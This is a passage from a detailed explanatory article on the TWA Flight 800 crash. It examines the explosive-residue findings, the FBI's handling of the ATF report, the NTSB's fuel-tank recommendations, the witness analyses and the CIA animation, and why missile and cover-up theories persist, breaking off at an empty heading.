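Kallstrom later told The American Spectator that Tobin had no experience with missile damage or with metal left for long in salt water, and had reached his view while tons of wreckage were still on the seabed. The last objection was fair in August, but it soon became much weaker because, according to Tobin, the FBI's bomb technicians had come to agree with him by about mid-September.

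Investigators looked for an innocent source of the explosive traces. Tobin had suggested early on that troops might have carried residue onto the aircraft, or that police might have trained sniffer dogs on it. Military records showed that the aircraft had carried soldiers, including eight bomb-disposal specialists, but the troops had been wearing new uniforms and the FBI thought contamination unlikely. In September 1996 the FAA announced that police at St. Louis airport had run an explosives exercise for sniffer dogs aboard the aircraft on 10 June, five weeks before the crash. The FBI judged the traces consistent with the explosives used that day, and Kerr considered the mystery solved.

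The American Spectator raised some good objections. The officer who ran the exercise had not written down the aircraft's tail number, and two wide-bodied jets were parked nearby. If his times were right, the crew had got on, boarded the passengers and left the gate in under half an hour. Tests had also shown that salt water removes all traces of high explosive within 24 hours, and much of the wreckage had spent weeks in the sea.

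The last objection, that the sea should have washed the residue away, also counts against a bomb. It points more towards contamination during or after recovery. Kerr said that chemists had swabbed the ships, vehicles and hangar to guard against this, but they could have missed a few traces. The origin of the residue remains uncertain. The physical case against a bomb rested on the condition of the metal, not on the dog exercise.

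### The ATF report

ATF's fire investigators briefed Vita on 23 December 1996, and he told them to put their fuel-tank theory in writing. Early in 1997 he told the FBI's deputy director, Bill Esposito, that a report was coming and offered a briefing, which the FBI never took up.

Kallstrom was angry when the report arrived on 13 March 1997. He refused it at first and accepted it only after Vita intervened. In a note of what he had heard, Vita wrote, "Kallstrom upset with report, locks him into eliminating missile." The Los Angeles Times quoted an FBI memo, approved by Kallstrom, that called the report "unprofessional" and "reprehensible" and a possible obstacle to a prosecution.

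Kallstrom told The American Spectator that he had feared what a defence lawyer would do with the report at a trial. But under *Brady*, prosecutors would have been responsible for disclosing it to the defence. Neither of the two assigned to the case remembered the report when GAO asked, and their office had no record of it. If the FBI was worried about a trial, it is odd that the prosecutors seem not to have had it.

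At the hearing, the FBI denied suppressing the report. Schiliro produced a letter from Kallstrom to Hall, dated 17 March 1997. Kallstrom began by saying that a copy was enclosed, then mostly complained that ATF had broken an agreement by writing the report at all. The letter had no signature. Schiliro said that FBI file copies normally have none and that he had no doubt the signed original had gone to the NTSB. Grassley replied that this was the only unsigned document among hundreds of Kallstrom's.

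GAO investigated between May and July 1999 and found several problems with the FBI's account:

- The NTSB had no record of receiving the report from the FBI, and its senior officials were certain that they never had.
- The unsigned letter in the FBI's file was an original, ready for signature, and not a file copy.
- An FBI official suggested that Kallstrom might never have signed it and that someone had then filed it by mistake.
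- Kallstrom and Schiliro still believed that the FBI had sent the report, but accepted that it might have fallen "through the cracks".

An administrative mistake is possible. It would also have produced the result Kallstrom wanted, since GAO reported that he had told ATF not to give the report to the NTSB.

The NTSB did have an unofficial copy of the report, which came from ATF. Kallstrom told The American Spectator that he was surprised to learn this when he mentioned the report to the NTSB. GAO found that because the copy was unofficial, the NTSB could not cite it in public and so could not use it to press the FAA for faster action on 747 fuel tanks.

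Before the hearing, The Independent's *Crash report `buried by FBI'* repeated a more serious claim, that suppressing the report had delayed mandatory safety checks on fuel tanks by almost a year. GAO did not estimate the length of any delay, and a year is hard to believe, mainly because the NTSB had already told the FAA what it thought was wrong with the tanks. ATF itself also took more than seven weeks to deliver the signed report, while it briefed Treasury officials.

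### The recommendations of December 1996

The NTSB sent its *Safety Recommendation* (1996) to the head of the FAA ten days before the ATF team briefed Vita. The Board wrote that the walls of the centre tank had bent outwards, as they would if something had exploded inside. The parts recovered from in and around the tank showed no bomb or missile damage. But the Board was still investigating what had ignited the vapour, and it listed a bomb or missile among the possibilities.

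The changes would have been useful even if a bomb had brought down Flight 800. The letter gave the example of Avianca Flight 203, a Boeing 727 that crashed in Colombia in 1989. A small bomb placed under a passenger seat did not break up the aircraft, but it punctured the centre tank and ignited the vapour, and the tank explosion destroyed the plane. Less flammable vapour might save a later aircraft from the same kind of attack.

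The NTSB also had results from a test on 26 August 1996, in which Boeing flew a 747 with about as little fuel in its centre tank as Flight 800 had carried. The crew first ran the air-conditioning units beneath the tank for about two hours on the ground. This heated the fuel by roughly 40°F, compared with the rise of 10 to 20°F given in TWA's handbook for pilots. The vapour was still too cool to explode before take-off. But as the aircraft climbed, the falling air pressure lowered the temperature needed for an explosion, and the mixture in the tank became explosive.

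There were four recommendations:

- The FAA should require design changes to keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks. The NTSB suggested nitrogen systems like those in some military aircraft, and insulation between tanks and nearby sources of heat.
- Until then, it should require changes in how airlines operated. On a 747, for example, crews could add cool fuel to the centre tank before a flight. The NTSB marked this one urgent.
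- Airlines should correct their flight handbooks to show how hot the tanks really became.
- Aircraft with tanks near heat sources should have temperature probes in them and displays in the cockpit.

The FBI agent who called the recommendations premature was a trained pilot who had attended the NTSB's accident courses, and Schiliro said that some of the companies involved shared the agent's doubts. The internal memo quoted by the Los Angeles Times accused the NTSB of "going off on a tangent" with a speculative theory. Nobody had found the source of the spark, but the NTSB was proposing to remove the vapour, and its evidence that the vapour could become explosive came from a test flight.

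The FAA was slow to act on the recommendations. It published a notice about them in the Federal Register (1997) on 3 April, while investigators were still considering a missile, a bomb and a mechanical fault. Lopez reported that the FAA had not adopted them by the first anniversary of the crash, and that the two safety agencies were arguing over what to do. The FBI closed its criminal case four months later, so the FAA no longer had any reason to wait for a verdict on sabotage.

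The FAA made more progress on possible sources of sparks than on the vapour. In July 2005 the NTSB's acting chairman, Mark Rosenker, praised it for removing ignition sources from several aircraft models. But he said that tanks were as flammable as they had been in 1996 and that the FAA had done "almost nothing" about the urgent recommendation, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Seeks FAA Action on Fuel Tank Flammability Recommendations* (2005). In December 2006 he still called progress slow and thought the rule the FAA had proposed by then did not go far enough, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2006). The NTSB's *Explosive Mixtures in Fuel Tanks on Transport Category Aircraft* records that the board eventually took the problem off its list of most wanted safety improvements because of the action taken on its recommendations. By Rosenker's account, the tanks were still just as flammable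 more than seven years after the FBI closed its case, so the dispute over the ATF report can explain very little of the delay.

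## What did the TWA Flight 800 witnesses see, and who examined their reports?

Most of the people who saw a streak of light that evening were probably watching the 747 itself, on fire after its fuel tank exploded. CIA analysts worked this out in the winter of 1996–97, mainly from the time sound takes to travel about ten miles. They had to rely on summaries of interviews that FBI agents had conducted while looking for a missile. The NTSB did not receive its own copies of those summaries until April 1998, 21 months after the crash.

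### How the FBI took the statements

FBI agents interviewed more than 300 people in the three days after the crash and another 300 in the following week, according to the NTSB's *Witness Group Study Report* (2000). The NTSB later counted 755 potential witnesses in the FBI's files. Agents had interviewed 105 of them more than once, including one person six times.

The agents kept no word-for-word record. An agent or a clerk typed a summary from the interview notes, sometimes weeks later, and nobody asked the witnesses to check it. An FBI agent named Otto told the NTSB that the bureau had begun to suspect a missile within days because many people had described a flare-like object. Agents then tended to write down details relevant to a missile and leave out the rest. One file contained a list of suggested questions, including "How long did the missile fly" and whether there were scorch marks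 at the launch site. Military missile specialists sat in on some of the interviews.

A witness who has mentioned only a light cannot answer a question about how long the missile flew without accepting that there was a missile. The NTSB cited a 1987 experiment in which the psychologists Smith and Ellsworth showed people a film of a staged bank robbery. Some of them then spoke to an interviewer who they knew had seen the film, and who asked what "the other guy's gun" looked like. That robber had no gun, but they were much more likely than others to describe one.

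The summaries contain signs of the same problem. One witness described a red ball rising. In the agent's summary, a fireball appears "upon impact". The word "impact" is not in the agent's notes, and neither the notes nor the summary mentions anything the ball could have hit.

Three witnesses gave a different starting point for the streak when agents questioned them again. One had reported a flare rising straight up from the ocean, but in June 1997 said it first appeared 15 to 20 degrees above the horizon. The NTSB thought careful questioning had clarified where the streak started. That may be right, but by then the CIA had told the FBI that the streaks were the burning aircraft, so the later questions could have been slanted too.

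The FBI also tried to locate a launch site. Douglas Matulewich, a deputy inspector in the Suffolk County police, went back with agents to the places where witnesses had stood and took compass bearings toward where they had reported seeing the flare. He found two points where the lines seemed to cross, and in September 1996 he suggested searching the sea around them for evidence of a missile. NTSB investigators later redrew the lines for eleven witnesses. Eight lines crossed the debris field where the rear fuselage had landed, so those witnesses may have been pointing at the falling plane. An error of five degrees in a bearing would have shifted one line by 4,440 feet and another by 7,738 feet, so the crossing points were a poor guide to a launch site.

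### The limits on the NTSB's own interviews

In the days after the crash, the NTSB announced that it would form a group to interview witnesses. It dropped the plan when federal criminal investigators asked for the accounts to stay confidential. One NTSB investigator read the FBI's notes and briefed colleagues, but the parties to the investigation saw none of the accounts at first. In November 1996 the FBI agreed to let a small NTSB group read summaries with the names blacked out and conduct a limited number of interviews with the FBI's cooperation.

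Confidentiality was a reasonable request while a suspect might be at large, but much less so a year later. The NTSB had planned to present the witness evidence at its public hearing in December 1997, weeks after the FBI closed its criminal case, but left it out after the FBI objected.

In its *Response to Petition for Reconsideration* (2014), a reply to critics, the NTSB agreed that its investigators had been unable to interview eyewitnesses during the initial investigation and that this had caused problems. When the witness summaries arrived in 1998, a second NTSB group decided that too much time had passed to interview the witnesses again. It re-interviewed only one, an airline captain, and safety investigators never questioned most of the others.

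### Timing the fall by sound

The FBI asked the CIA for help because foreign terrorists might have been involved. A small team of CIA weapons analysts worked through summaries from 244 witnesses. One analyst later described the work in the CIA's *The Crash of TWA Flight 800*, a secret article the agency released in 2022.

The team needed to know whether the streaks came before or after the first explosion. The Village Voice's *Flight 800's Last Stage* reported that experts on the investigation disagreed. The flight recorders had lost power when the tank exploded at about 13,800 feet, and after that radar showed roughly where the plane was on the map but not its altitude. Nobody knew how long it had taken to fall.

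The analysts used sound as a clock:

1. Sound travels at about 1,116 feet per second at sea level and 1,062 in the colder air at 13,800 feet. The average is 1,089.
2. One witness was in a beachfront condominium about ten miles from the explosion. In 49 seconds, sound covers 49 × 1,089 = 53,361 feet, or 10.1 miles. He would therefore have heard the explosion 49 seconds after it happened.
3. He said he heard loud sounds immediately after two fireballs hit the water. Light reaches an observer almost instantly, so the wreckage must have hit the water about 49 seconds after the explosion.
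4. A man in a small boat was closer, and the sound needed 42 seconds to reach him. He heard a concussion just as he saw a wing come off. The wing therefore separated about 42 seconds after the explosion and seven seconds before the wreckage hit the water. This produced the two fireballs that many people saw.

The plane split into two fireballs 42 seconds after its fuel tank exploded. A witness who saw a flare climb for 15 seconds and then split into two fireballs would have first seen it 27 seconds after the explosion, so it cannot have been a missile on its way to an intact aircraft. To have seen such a missile, a witness would need to have noticed something more than 42 seconds before the split, and the analysts knew of nobody who had.

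The method worked partly by luck. If the plane had gone down two or three miles farther out, the sound would have arrived 10 to 15 seconds later, well after the wreckage had hit the water, and the sequence would have been much less clear.

The assumed speed of sound has little effect on the result. The NTSB used 1,074 feet per second, which allows for the strongest headwind and changes 49 seconds to just under 50. A bigger concern is that the result depends on a few people's memory of the order of events, and the NTSB's witness group warned against relying on individual accounts. But the error would have to be very large for that 15-second flare to have appeared before the tank exploded. The man in the condominium would have had to wait 27 seconds for the boom after the fireballs hit the water, and he remembered no delay.

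Another account in the NTSB's study supports the same conclusion. A witness 8.5 nautical miles from the plane saw a reddish object burst into a larger fire, and heard two explosions about 15 seconds later. Sound from the tank explosion would have taken about 47 seconds to reach the witness. If the witness heard that explosion, the larger fire appeared about 32 seconds after the tank exploded.

### Was the loud sound the fuel tank?

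The calculation assumes that the boom came from the tank explosion. Some critics suggested that people had instead heard a missile's warhead explode, or the missile being launched from a boat.

The CIA's case would be stronger if the boom came from something that happened after the tank exploded. If the boom began ten seconds after that explosion, the plane took nearly a minute to fall, and the streaks appeared even longer after the first explosion. Only an earlier boom would support the missile theory. The cockpit voice recorder was still running before the tank exploded, and it picked up nothing unusual until an abrupt sound just before it stopped. The CIA admitted that it could not be certain the recorder would have picked up a warhead exploding.

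It had better arguments about loudness and distance. A shoulder-launched missile's warhead is about as loud as a hand grenade, and most witnesses were at least nine miles away, but the actual sound shook a 70-ton bridge 11 miles from the plane. The sound of a launch near the shore would have reached the closest people almost at once and others much later. Instead, people spread along the coast all reported a boom within five seconds of the debris hitting the water.

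Acoustics experts at NASA checked whether the tank explosion could have been loud enough for the witnesses to hear. They estimated that it released as much energy as 20 pounds of TNT. According to the NTSB, they predicted by one method that all 60 witnesses they could model would probably have heard it, and by a second method that all 83 on the NTSB's list would have. That answers the doubt about whether people could hear it, but not whether such an explosion could shake a bridge.

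### Checks that do not depend on sound

The most convincing check is a radio call that David McClaine, the captain of an Eastwind Airlines flight, made 38 seconds after Flight 800's recorders stopped. He was probably reporting the large fireball late in the break-up, because he used the word "just", which a pilot is unlikely to say after waiting 38 seconds. A US military satellite detected a large heat source one second after he began speaking. The CIA linked this heat to the wing coming off, which happened about three seconds after the detection according to the sound calculation. The mismatch is small, given that the times are approximate.

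A military helicopter crew provides another rough check. The co-pilot said he had headed for the scene immediately, at full power. Mayer, who chaired the NTSB's witness group, calculated in *Witnesses*, his slides for the Board, that the helicopter set off about 43 seconds after the tank exploded. That would mean the crew saw a fireball near the end of the fall. But one of the crew, Baur, told officials as soon as he landed that he thought he had seen a missile, according to an anonymous source in The Minnesota Daily's *Military pilot supports missile theory*. He may have described the light accurately but been wrong about what it was.

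The CIA also relied on a man standing on a bridge at Beach Lane, on Long Island. He saw a white light zigzag upwards for about 15 seconds, arch over and disappear. A fireball appeared two or three seconds later. The light had first appeared above one house, and the fireball fell behind another. Analysts measured the directions to both houses from the bridge. Flight 800 was in line with the first house when it exploded, and radar showed it moving about 15 degrees to the man's left, towards the second house, during the next 49 seconds.

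The directions fit well, but the interview records are less clear. In his first two interviews, the man, whose name was Wire, said the light had come off the beach or up from the ground. CIA analysts told the NTSB that he had clarified in a later interview that the light was already in the air when he noticed it, but the FBI never gave the NTSB a record of that interview. The Village Voice's *Still Bearing Witness* reported the complaint that investigators had treated Wire's recollections as utterly precise. That is a fair criticism of the weight they gave his account, although the radio call independently supports the same timing.

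The two agencies disagreed about what Dwight Brumley saw as a passenger on USAir Flight 217, about 21,000 feet up. He reported that a small aircraft passed beneath him, followed by a flare-like object that he had no doubt was a missile. The CIA estimated that ten seconds separated the two sightings. Radar had tracked the small aircraft, a Navy patrol plane, and by that timing the flare appeared just as Flight 800 exploded, with a position and direction that matched Flight 800's. The CIA concluded that he had seen Flight 800 just after the explosion. Mayer put the gap at 15 to 20 seconds and used radar to argue that the explosion was outside the view from Brumley's window. Both agencies ruled out a missile strike, but their reasons conflict, so his account adds little to the case against a missile.

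### The animation

Late on 30 December 1996, the CIA's analysts first realised what the witnesses had probably seen, and they telephoned the FBI the next morning. They gave a formal briefing in New York on 6 February 1997. On 28 March, almost eight months before the FBI closed the criminal case, the CIA wrote to the FBI's Kallstrom that no missile attack had occurred.

The analysts thought they needed a film to convince people without technical training. Managers approved the money in February. The team filmed at places where witnesses had stood to get accurate backdrops, and animators and the CIA's own video staff turned the analysis into a single sequence. Kallstrom and about 30 others saw an early version in June 1997. On 18 November he showed the finished video in full at the news conference that ended the criminal inquiry.

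According to the CIA, several hundred million people eventually saw at least part of the video. Most of the responses were favourable, including some from victims' relatives, but a few people accused the government of faking it to hide the real cause of the crash. Congressman James Traficant, who sat on the House aviation subcommittee, wrote to thank the analysts and urged the CIA to explain the work more fully to the public.

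Kallstrom later claimed on television that all 244 witnesses had seen events after the tank exploded. In its March memo, the CIA made that claim only about the sightings that had caused the most concern. An animation also has to show one flight path, even where the evidence allows several.

### Did the broken aircraft climb?

The most disputed part of the video showed the 747 climbing steeply after losing its nose, from 13,800 feet to about 17,000 feet, before it fell. The climb was meant to explain why so many people had seen a light go up.

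It is physically plausible that the plane climbed after its nose broke off. Losing the nose made the plane lighter, while its wings produced much the same lift. Its centre of mass also moved back, which tilted the front of the remaining aircraft upwards. The NTSB ran its own simulations using Boeing's estimates of these changes, and the aircraft climbed in those too. It made little difference whether the engines were idling or at full thrust. The NTSB said it had worked independently of the CIA.

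The critics who petitioned the NTSB in 2013 objected that its simulated path left the radar track just where the climb began, and accused it of manipulating the simulated controls to make the aircraft rise. The NTSB replied that it had not moved the controls but had only banked the aircraft to follow the radar track, and that banking reduces the lift available for climbing. It also said the critics had assumed the radar's bearings were about ten times more accurate than they were.

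Poor radar data weakens the case for the climb as well. Data from one long-range radar suggested that the aircraft kept rising, but the altitude estimate could be off by 3,000 feet either way, nearly as much as the 3,200-foot climb in the animation. The critics also complained that the CIA had not consulted Boeing. The NTSB called this irrelevant to its work, which is true but does not answer the criticism of the CIA.

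Even if the plane did climb after it exploded, the climb explains less than the video implied. From ten nautical miles away, a rise of 3,200 feet spans only about three degrees, roughly the width of two fingers at arm's length. From the Beach Lane bridge, the plane moved about 15 degrees sideways during its fall. Most people would have seen a light drift along the coast and rise a little, rather than shoot straight up. The timing argument holds whether or not the plane climbed, because it depends on when the plane exploded.

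### What the NTSB found in the full set

The NTSB's second group studied three times as many accounts as the CIA had. Its members came from the NTSB, the FAA, Boeing, TWA, and the pilots' and machinists' unions. Nine readers filled in a standard worksheet for each witness, with at least two reading every account. They disagreed on at least one key item for 361 of the 755 potential witnesses, which shows how ambiguous the FBI's summaries were.

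The group accepted 736 people as witnesses, some of whom reported more than one thing:

| What witnesses reported | Number |
| --- | --- |
| A fireball | 599 |
| A fireball that split in two | 200 |
| A streak of light | 258 |
| Both a streak and a fireball | 210 |
| A streak rising vertically or nearly so | 38 |
| A sound | 239 |

The group concluded that the streak "may have been" the aircraft in crippled flight, and that most of the accounts were generally consistent with this. The 38 accounts of a vertical streak seemed inconsistent with it. All the members agreed that the witness accounts alone could neither prove nor refute any particular cause. Their agreement is somewhat more credible because they included representatives of Boeing and TWA, which would have gained a good deal from a missile finding.

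In August 2000 the Board found that the streak was unrelated to a missile, partly because the wreckage showed no missile damage.

Mayer counted 56 people, more than a fifth of the 258 streak witnesses, who reported that the streak rose almost vertically, started at the surface or horizon, or both. Their accounts are the critics' best evidence. The NTSB explained them by saying that witnesses saw the crippled plane in flight, that their interviews were poorly summarized, or that they misremembered. These explanations are reasonable in general, but the NTSB could not show which one applied to any given witness, largely because it had not done the interviews.

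*TWA Flight 800 Missile Theory* (Goddard, 2001) quotes an earlier NTSB study, which found that 94 percent of 102 witnesses who gave information about the streak, or about 96 people, said it had come from the surface. The second study found only 18, because it counted only those who seemed to have watched the streak begin. The stricter test makes sense, since a person who first notices a light in mid-air may assume it came from the ground. But both totals depend so heavily on how someone reads an agent's summary that neither is a reliable count of what people saw.

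### What would a missile have looked like?

In April 2000 the US Army fired several Stinger shoulder-launched missiles at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida while the NTSB watched. FlightGlobal reported that the agency felt its investigation would be incomplete unless it could discount the missile theory with scientific evidence. Visibility was at least as good as on the night of the crash. Observers were as far as 14 miles away, and all of them saw a rapidly rising light, according to Mayer.

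The test therefore showed that many of the Flight 800 witnesses could have seen a missile if there had been one. Mayer argued that they would then have seen more than they reported: a fast rising light from the missile, then a second, slower streak from the crippled aircraft, and finally the fireball. In his slides, he answered "No" to the question of whether witnesses had described anything like this. Almost all of them had reported a single streak, but the NTSB's study named three people who had each seen two rising streaks.

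Goddard argued that people who had watched real missile firings for the NTSB gave descriptions virtually identical to those of the Flight 800 witnesses. The descriptions may well have been that similar. A burning aircraft and a missile can both look like a flare from ten miles away, so the timing matters more than the resemblance.

The CIA's argument that witnesses to a missile would have seen the airliner is weaker. It reasoned that the sky was still light enough for anyone watching a missile to have seen the plane it was about to hit, yet the people who suspected a missile had noticed no plane. Mayer's slides called the intact aircraft visible but "not very noticeable", so a person could easily have missed it. Seven witnesses did report an aircraft separate from the streak.

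Flying's *NTSB Rejects TWA Flight 800 Missile Claim* reported that the 2013 petitioners included Hughes, who also appeared in a documentary arguing that missiles had destroyed the plane. They submitted 20 more FBI interview summaries. Eight described a rising light, three of them from the ground, the sea or the horizon. The NTSB calculated that if all 20 people were new witnesses, the share of witnesses to a streak of light who said it began at the surface or horizon would rise from 9.7 to 10.5 percent.

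The petitioners also objected to how Mayer had treated one man, Witness 649. Mayer had told the Board that two flagpoles marked the limits of what the man had seen. An FBI sketch shows that they were telephone poles, and the petitioners said the man had never described them as limits. The petitioners put the poles at compass bearings of 196 and 209 degrees, a range that would include the point where Flight 800 lost power, at about 197. The NTSB replied that an agent had stood with the man and measured 185 and 187 degrees. From Long Island, those bearings are to the left of the explosion, farther along the plane's path, where the burning wreckage would have been some seconds later.

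## Why do missile and cover-up theories about TWA Flight 800 persist?

The physical evidence counts heavily against a missile, but the official account still has gaps. The NTSB never proved where the spark came from, and it could not explain why some witnesses had seen a light climb almost straight up. The agencies' secrecy made these gaps look deliberate. Experiments on the Flight 800 case suggest that more openness would have reduced belief in a cover-up, though probably only modestly.

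### Three theories

People who reject the official account do not agree on what destroyed the plane. Their theories predict different evidence:

| Theory | Wreckage | Radar | Who would have to keep silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorists fired a shoulder-launched missile | Damage around one point of impact, and perhaps launch debris on the seabed | Possibly nothing, since the missile is small and fast | The attackers, and any officials who found out |
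| The US Navy hit the plane by accident | Fragment damage from a larger warhead | A larger object approaching the plane, and military records of a launch | The launch crew, commanders, contractors and many investigators |
| Someone planted a bomb | Pitted and torn metal around one spot | Nothing approaching | The bombers, and any officials who found out |

The FBI looked hard for a shoulder-launched missile. According to The American Spectator, the plane was near the limit of such a weapon's range, but military analysts concluded that a Stinger could have reached it. Agents on the salvage trawlers had a nine-page manual describing what a launch leaves behind, such as an ejector can and a spent battery. The trawlers dredged some areas as many as 20 times without finding a missile part.

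The clean radar record is weaker evidence against this theory. The Islip radar took a reading only once every 4.6 seconds, according to the CIA, so it would have had two or three chances to detect a missile that flew for ten seconds. Part of the area where the left wing met the fuselage was also missing, so a missile could in principle have struck there, though the missing section isn't evidence that one did.

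A Navy missile should have left much more evidence. In their *First Amended Complaint for Damages* (2022), relatives of victims sued the Navy, the Defense Department, the Missile Defense Agency and the contractors Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, and accused the FBI and the CIA of hiding the truth. The number of people a cover-up would involve does not disprove the theory, because large organisations do keep military secrets. But Boeing and TWA had experts in the hangar, and the families' lawsuits against them gave both companies a strong reason to expose a Navy missile.

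The bomb theory requires the fewest people to keep quiet. The American Spectator reported that Ramzi Yousef had experimented with placing a small charge above the centre fuel tank, and such a bomb might leave little trace. The NTSB was also less categorical about a small charge on the tank than about a missile strike. Even so, the bomb theory seems to have attracted less interest than the missile theories, perhaps because it does not explain the streaks of light.

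### Early claims and the 1997 poll

In November 1996 Pierre Salinger, who had been President Kennedy's press secretary, announced in Cannes that the Navy had shot down the plane and that the government was hiding it. He said his proof came from French intelligence. Reporters soon found that it was an email, written by a retired airline pilot, that had been circulating online for at least six weeks. Newspapers and television covered the internet rumour because of Salinger's reputation. The Maclean's article *Will authorities revisit TWA 800?* describes the crash as a major early test of the internet's ability to break news.

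In March 1997 NBC's *Dateline* polled 505 people, and 48 percent believed there was a cover-up. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Both inquiries were still open, so respondents had no final explanation to accept or reject.

That year the journalist James Sanders published a book arguing that reddish-brown residue on the seats came from missile fuel. The NTSB found that the residue was consistent with the seats' glue, and NASA's tests supported this. A TWA pilot working on the investigation had taken the fabric samples from the hangar. The pilot pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and a court convicted Sanders and his wife over the theft.

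Kristina Borjesson, a CBS News producer, also obtained a piece of the fabric and was looking for a laboratory to test it when the FBI called it stolen evidence. CBS handed it over, and Borjesson lost her job a few weeks later, according to Democracy Now!'s *Did U.S. Gov't Lie about TWA Flight 800 Crash?*. The FBI had good reason to recover the fabric, but testing by an outside laboratory, with both sides watching, might have settled the matter.

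Some dissent also came from inside the official investigation. The machinists' union, a party to the NTSB's inquiry, argued that the fuel tank had exploded because the plane was already breaking up. It concluded that the cause was unknown and did not endorse a missile theory.

### The 2013 documentary and petition

Borjesson later directed *TWA Flight 800*, a documentary that the Epix channel broadcast on 17 July 2013. She produced it with Tom Stalcup, a physicist who had spent years challenging the official account. A month before the broadcast, they helped publicise a petition asking the NTSB to change its finding. The petitioners included Stalcup, relatives of victims, and several former investigators, among them Henry Hughes.

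Their main argument was that radar echoes showed debris between a third and half a nautical mile south of the plane about 8.5 seconds after the explosion. Stalcup told Democracy Now! that this meant a sideways detonation at four times the speed of sound, far more violent than burning fuel vapour.

The petitioners had to calculate how fast the debris must have been going when it left the plane, because the radar did not measure that speed. Debris that covered half a nautical mile (about 3,040 feet) in 8.5 seconds would have averaged about 360 feet per second, roughly a third of the speed of sound.

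Even the distance the debris supposedly moved was doubtful, because it was no larger than the disagreement between radars. The NTSB pointed out that nine radars had tracked the intact plane, and that some placed it as much as half a nautical mile from where the Islip radar did. A radar echo also does not show which piece of debris produced it, so two successive echoes may come from different pieces. This answer is convincing and rebuts most of what was new in the petition.

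The petitioners' other physical evidence was no stronger:

- **Jagged fractures.** They cited "spike-tooth" fractures, which form when metal tears very quickly. Barry Shabel, a metallurgist who advised the FBI, had found 117, about 90 of them on loose pieces from many parts of the plane. A warhead should have produced a cluster.
- **Explosive traces.** They claimed about 100 detections but gave the NTSB no documents to support this. The FBI laboratory had confirmed traces on three of more than 115 pieces.
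- **An expert witness.** They said that Major Frederick Meyer, a military witness, had given compelling evidence of a missile. In his NTSB interview Meyer had said, "I didn't say it was a missile". He described a streak with a steady path and no smoke trail.

The FBI should have given a better answer to one claim about explosives. Jim Speer, who worked on the investigation for the pilots' union, said in the film that he took a piece of wreckage to the FBI's testing machine at the hangar and it tested positive. He said agents pushed him aside, then told him the machine often gave false positives. Stalcup said FBI chemists had told the filmmakers otherwise, and that the piece, which came from the right wing, had disappeared. The FBI's laboratory report recorded no explosives on the right wing. A positive result from a field machine only justifies a laboratory test, but Speer could not check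 what had happened to his sample.

Hughes said in the film that someone had cut his report of nearly 500 pages without telling him. He also said the NTSB had ordered him not to write an analysis, in which he would have concluded that the explosive force came from outside the plane. The NTSB replied that it does not always ask group leaders for an analysis. That may be normal practice, but an analysis by Hughes would have put his disagreement on record before the Board voted.

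James Kallstrom called the claims preposterous and suggested that the former investigators had waited for their pensions before speaking. The suggestion was unfair to Hughes, who had publicly criticised the FBI's handling of the evidence at a 1999 hearing, though he did not argue there that a missile had destroyed the plane.

On 2 July 2014 the NTSB denied the petition in full. It had already rejected one from Stalcup in 2003. This time, Flying reported, it gave the review to staff who had not worked on the original investigation, and they met the petitioners' representatives and heard from an eyewitness. That was a sensible precaution, although the agency was still judging its own work. The NTSB had been less open in July 2013. Flying reported that it invited reporters to see the reconstructed plane then but barred Hughes and other former investigators who appeared in the film.

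### Lawsuits and released records

The main lawsuits over the crash assumed a mechanical fault. The law firm Kreindler, which represented the largest group of families, sued TWA and Boeing in October 1996, while federal agencies were still concentrating on a bomb or a missile.

Critics mostly used the courts to obtain records. Ray Lahr, a retired airline pilot, sued in 2003 for the calculations behind the claim that the 747 climbed after the explosion. In 2006 a judge ordered the government to release some of them. The judge wrote that Lahr's evidence, viewed in the light most favourable to him, was enough to suggest improper conduct, but added that this was not a finding.

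Stalcup spent about ten years suing for records. In April 2021 he presented the results to a group of relatives, who sued in June 2022. They alleged that the Navy and its contractors had been testing an upgraded radar for the Aegis missile system off New York and New Jersey, and that a missile had hit the plane by mistake.

In *Memorandum and Order on Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Kelley (2023) declined to dismiss the case and ordered its transfer to another court. The order dealt only with where the families could sue and whether they had sued too late. At that stage a judge must accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the order was not a ruling that a missile had hit the plane. Kelley also twice wrongly described the official explanation as an "engine malfunction".

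The families' most important claim is that Navy radar tapes show an object heading straight for Flight 800. The NTSB had found no such track, but its 2014 answer concerned civilian radar data. Independent experts would need to examine the tapes and establish where they came from. The alleged missile tests are weaker evidence. In Kelley's summary, the only dated live-warhead firing took place in May 1996, two months before the crash.

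The government's firm denials helped the families in court. Kelley reasoned that because federal agencies had so thoroughly dismissed the missile theory, relatives could reasonably have stopped looking until they saw Stalcup's records. If the case reaches trial, the jury will not see the NTSB's probable cause finding, because federal law bars the Board's final report from civil suits, though it allows investigators' factual reports.

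The lawsuit was still open at the end of April 2026, less than three months before the thirtieth anniversary of the crash. Supporters of the theory have treated its allegations as established. Cashill, for example, reprinted long passages from it under the title *What We Now KNOW About TWA Flight 800*.

### How far the agencies fed the distrust

The CIA film shown at the FBI's closing news conference helped make Stalcup one of the official account's most persistent critics. He says he became interested in the crash while watching the conference on television. When he saw the CIA's emblem and heard the film's repeated statement that witnesses had not seen a missile, he told his girlfriend, "Must have been a missile."

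The FBI had a legitimate reason to ask the CIA for help, but much less reason to let the CIA explain the result to the public. The NTSB could have presented the same sound-timing argument and published the calculations behind it.

The NTSB was also more involved in the film than its later statements suggested. In 2014 it stressed that it had run its flight simulations independently of the CIA. But according to The American Spectator, CIA director George Tenet wrote to a congressman in January 1998 that his agency had made more than 40 changes to the film at the NTSB's suggestion, and that NTSB managers had approved its release. Both accounts can be true, but a sceptic who later learned of the letter had some reason to feel misled.

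The two agencies also disparaged each other in briefings. The American Spectator, which took Kallstrom's side, reported that the NTSB's chairman and senior staff ridiculed rival theories in private briefings while FBI teams were still investigating a missile and a bomb. At one FBI news conference, a man asked why the Navy was helping to recover the wreckage when it was a suspect. Kallstrom had him removed. The question was reasonable, even if the Navy's divers were the obvious choice.

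Some witnesses made more serious accusations. One said in the film that FBI agents had told him, "You saw nothing." Borjesson said that agents had warned another witness to keep quiet if she wanted to become an American citizen. Without recordings of the interviews, nobody can confirm or refute these accounts.

Better conduct would not have identified the spark, and Shane Miller, a scholar of rhetoric, attributes much of the theories' appeal to that gap. But the missile theories have a larger gap, because nobody has identified a missile or a launcher. The NTSB also listed 25 other fuel-tank explosions or fires going back to 1963, and estimated that a tank exploded somewhere in the world about once every four years.

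### Would more openness have helped?

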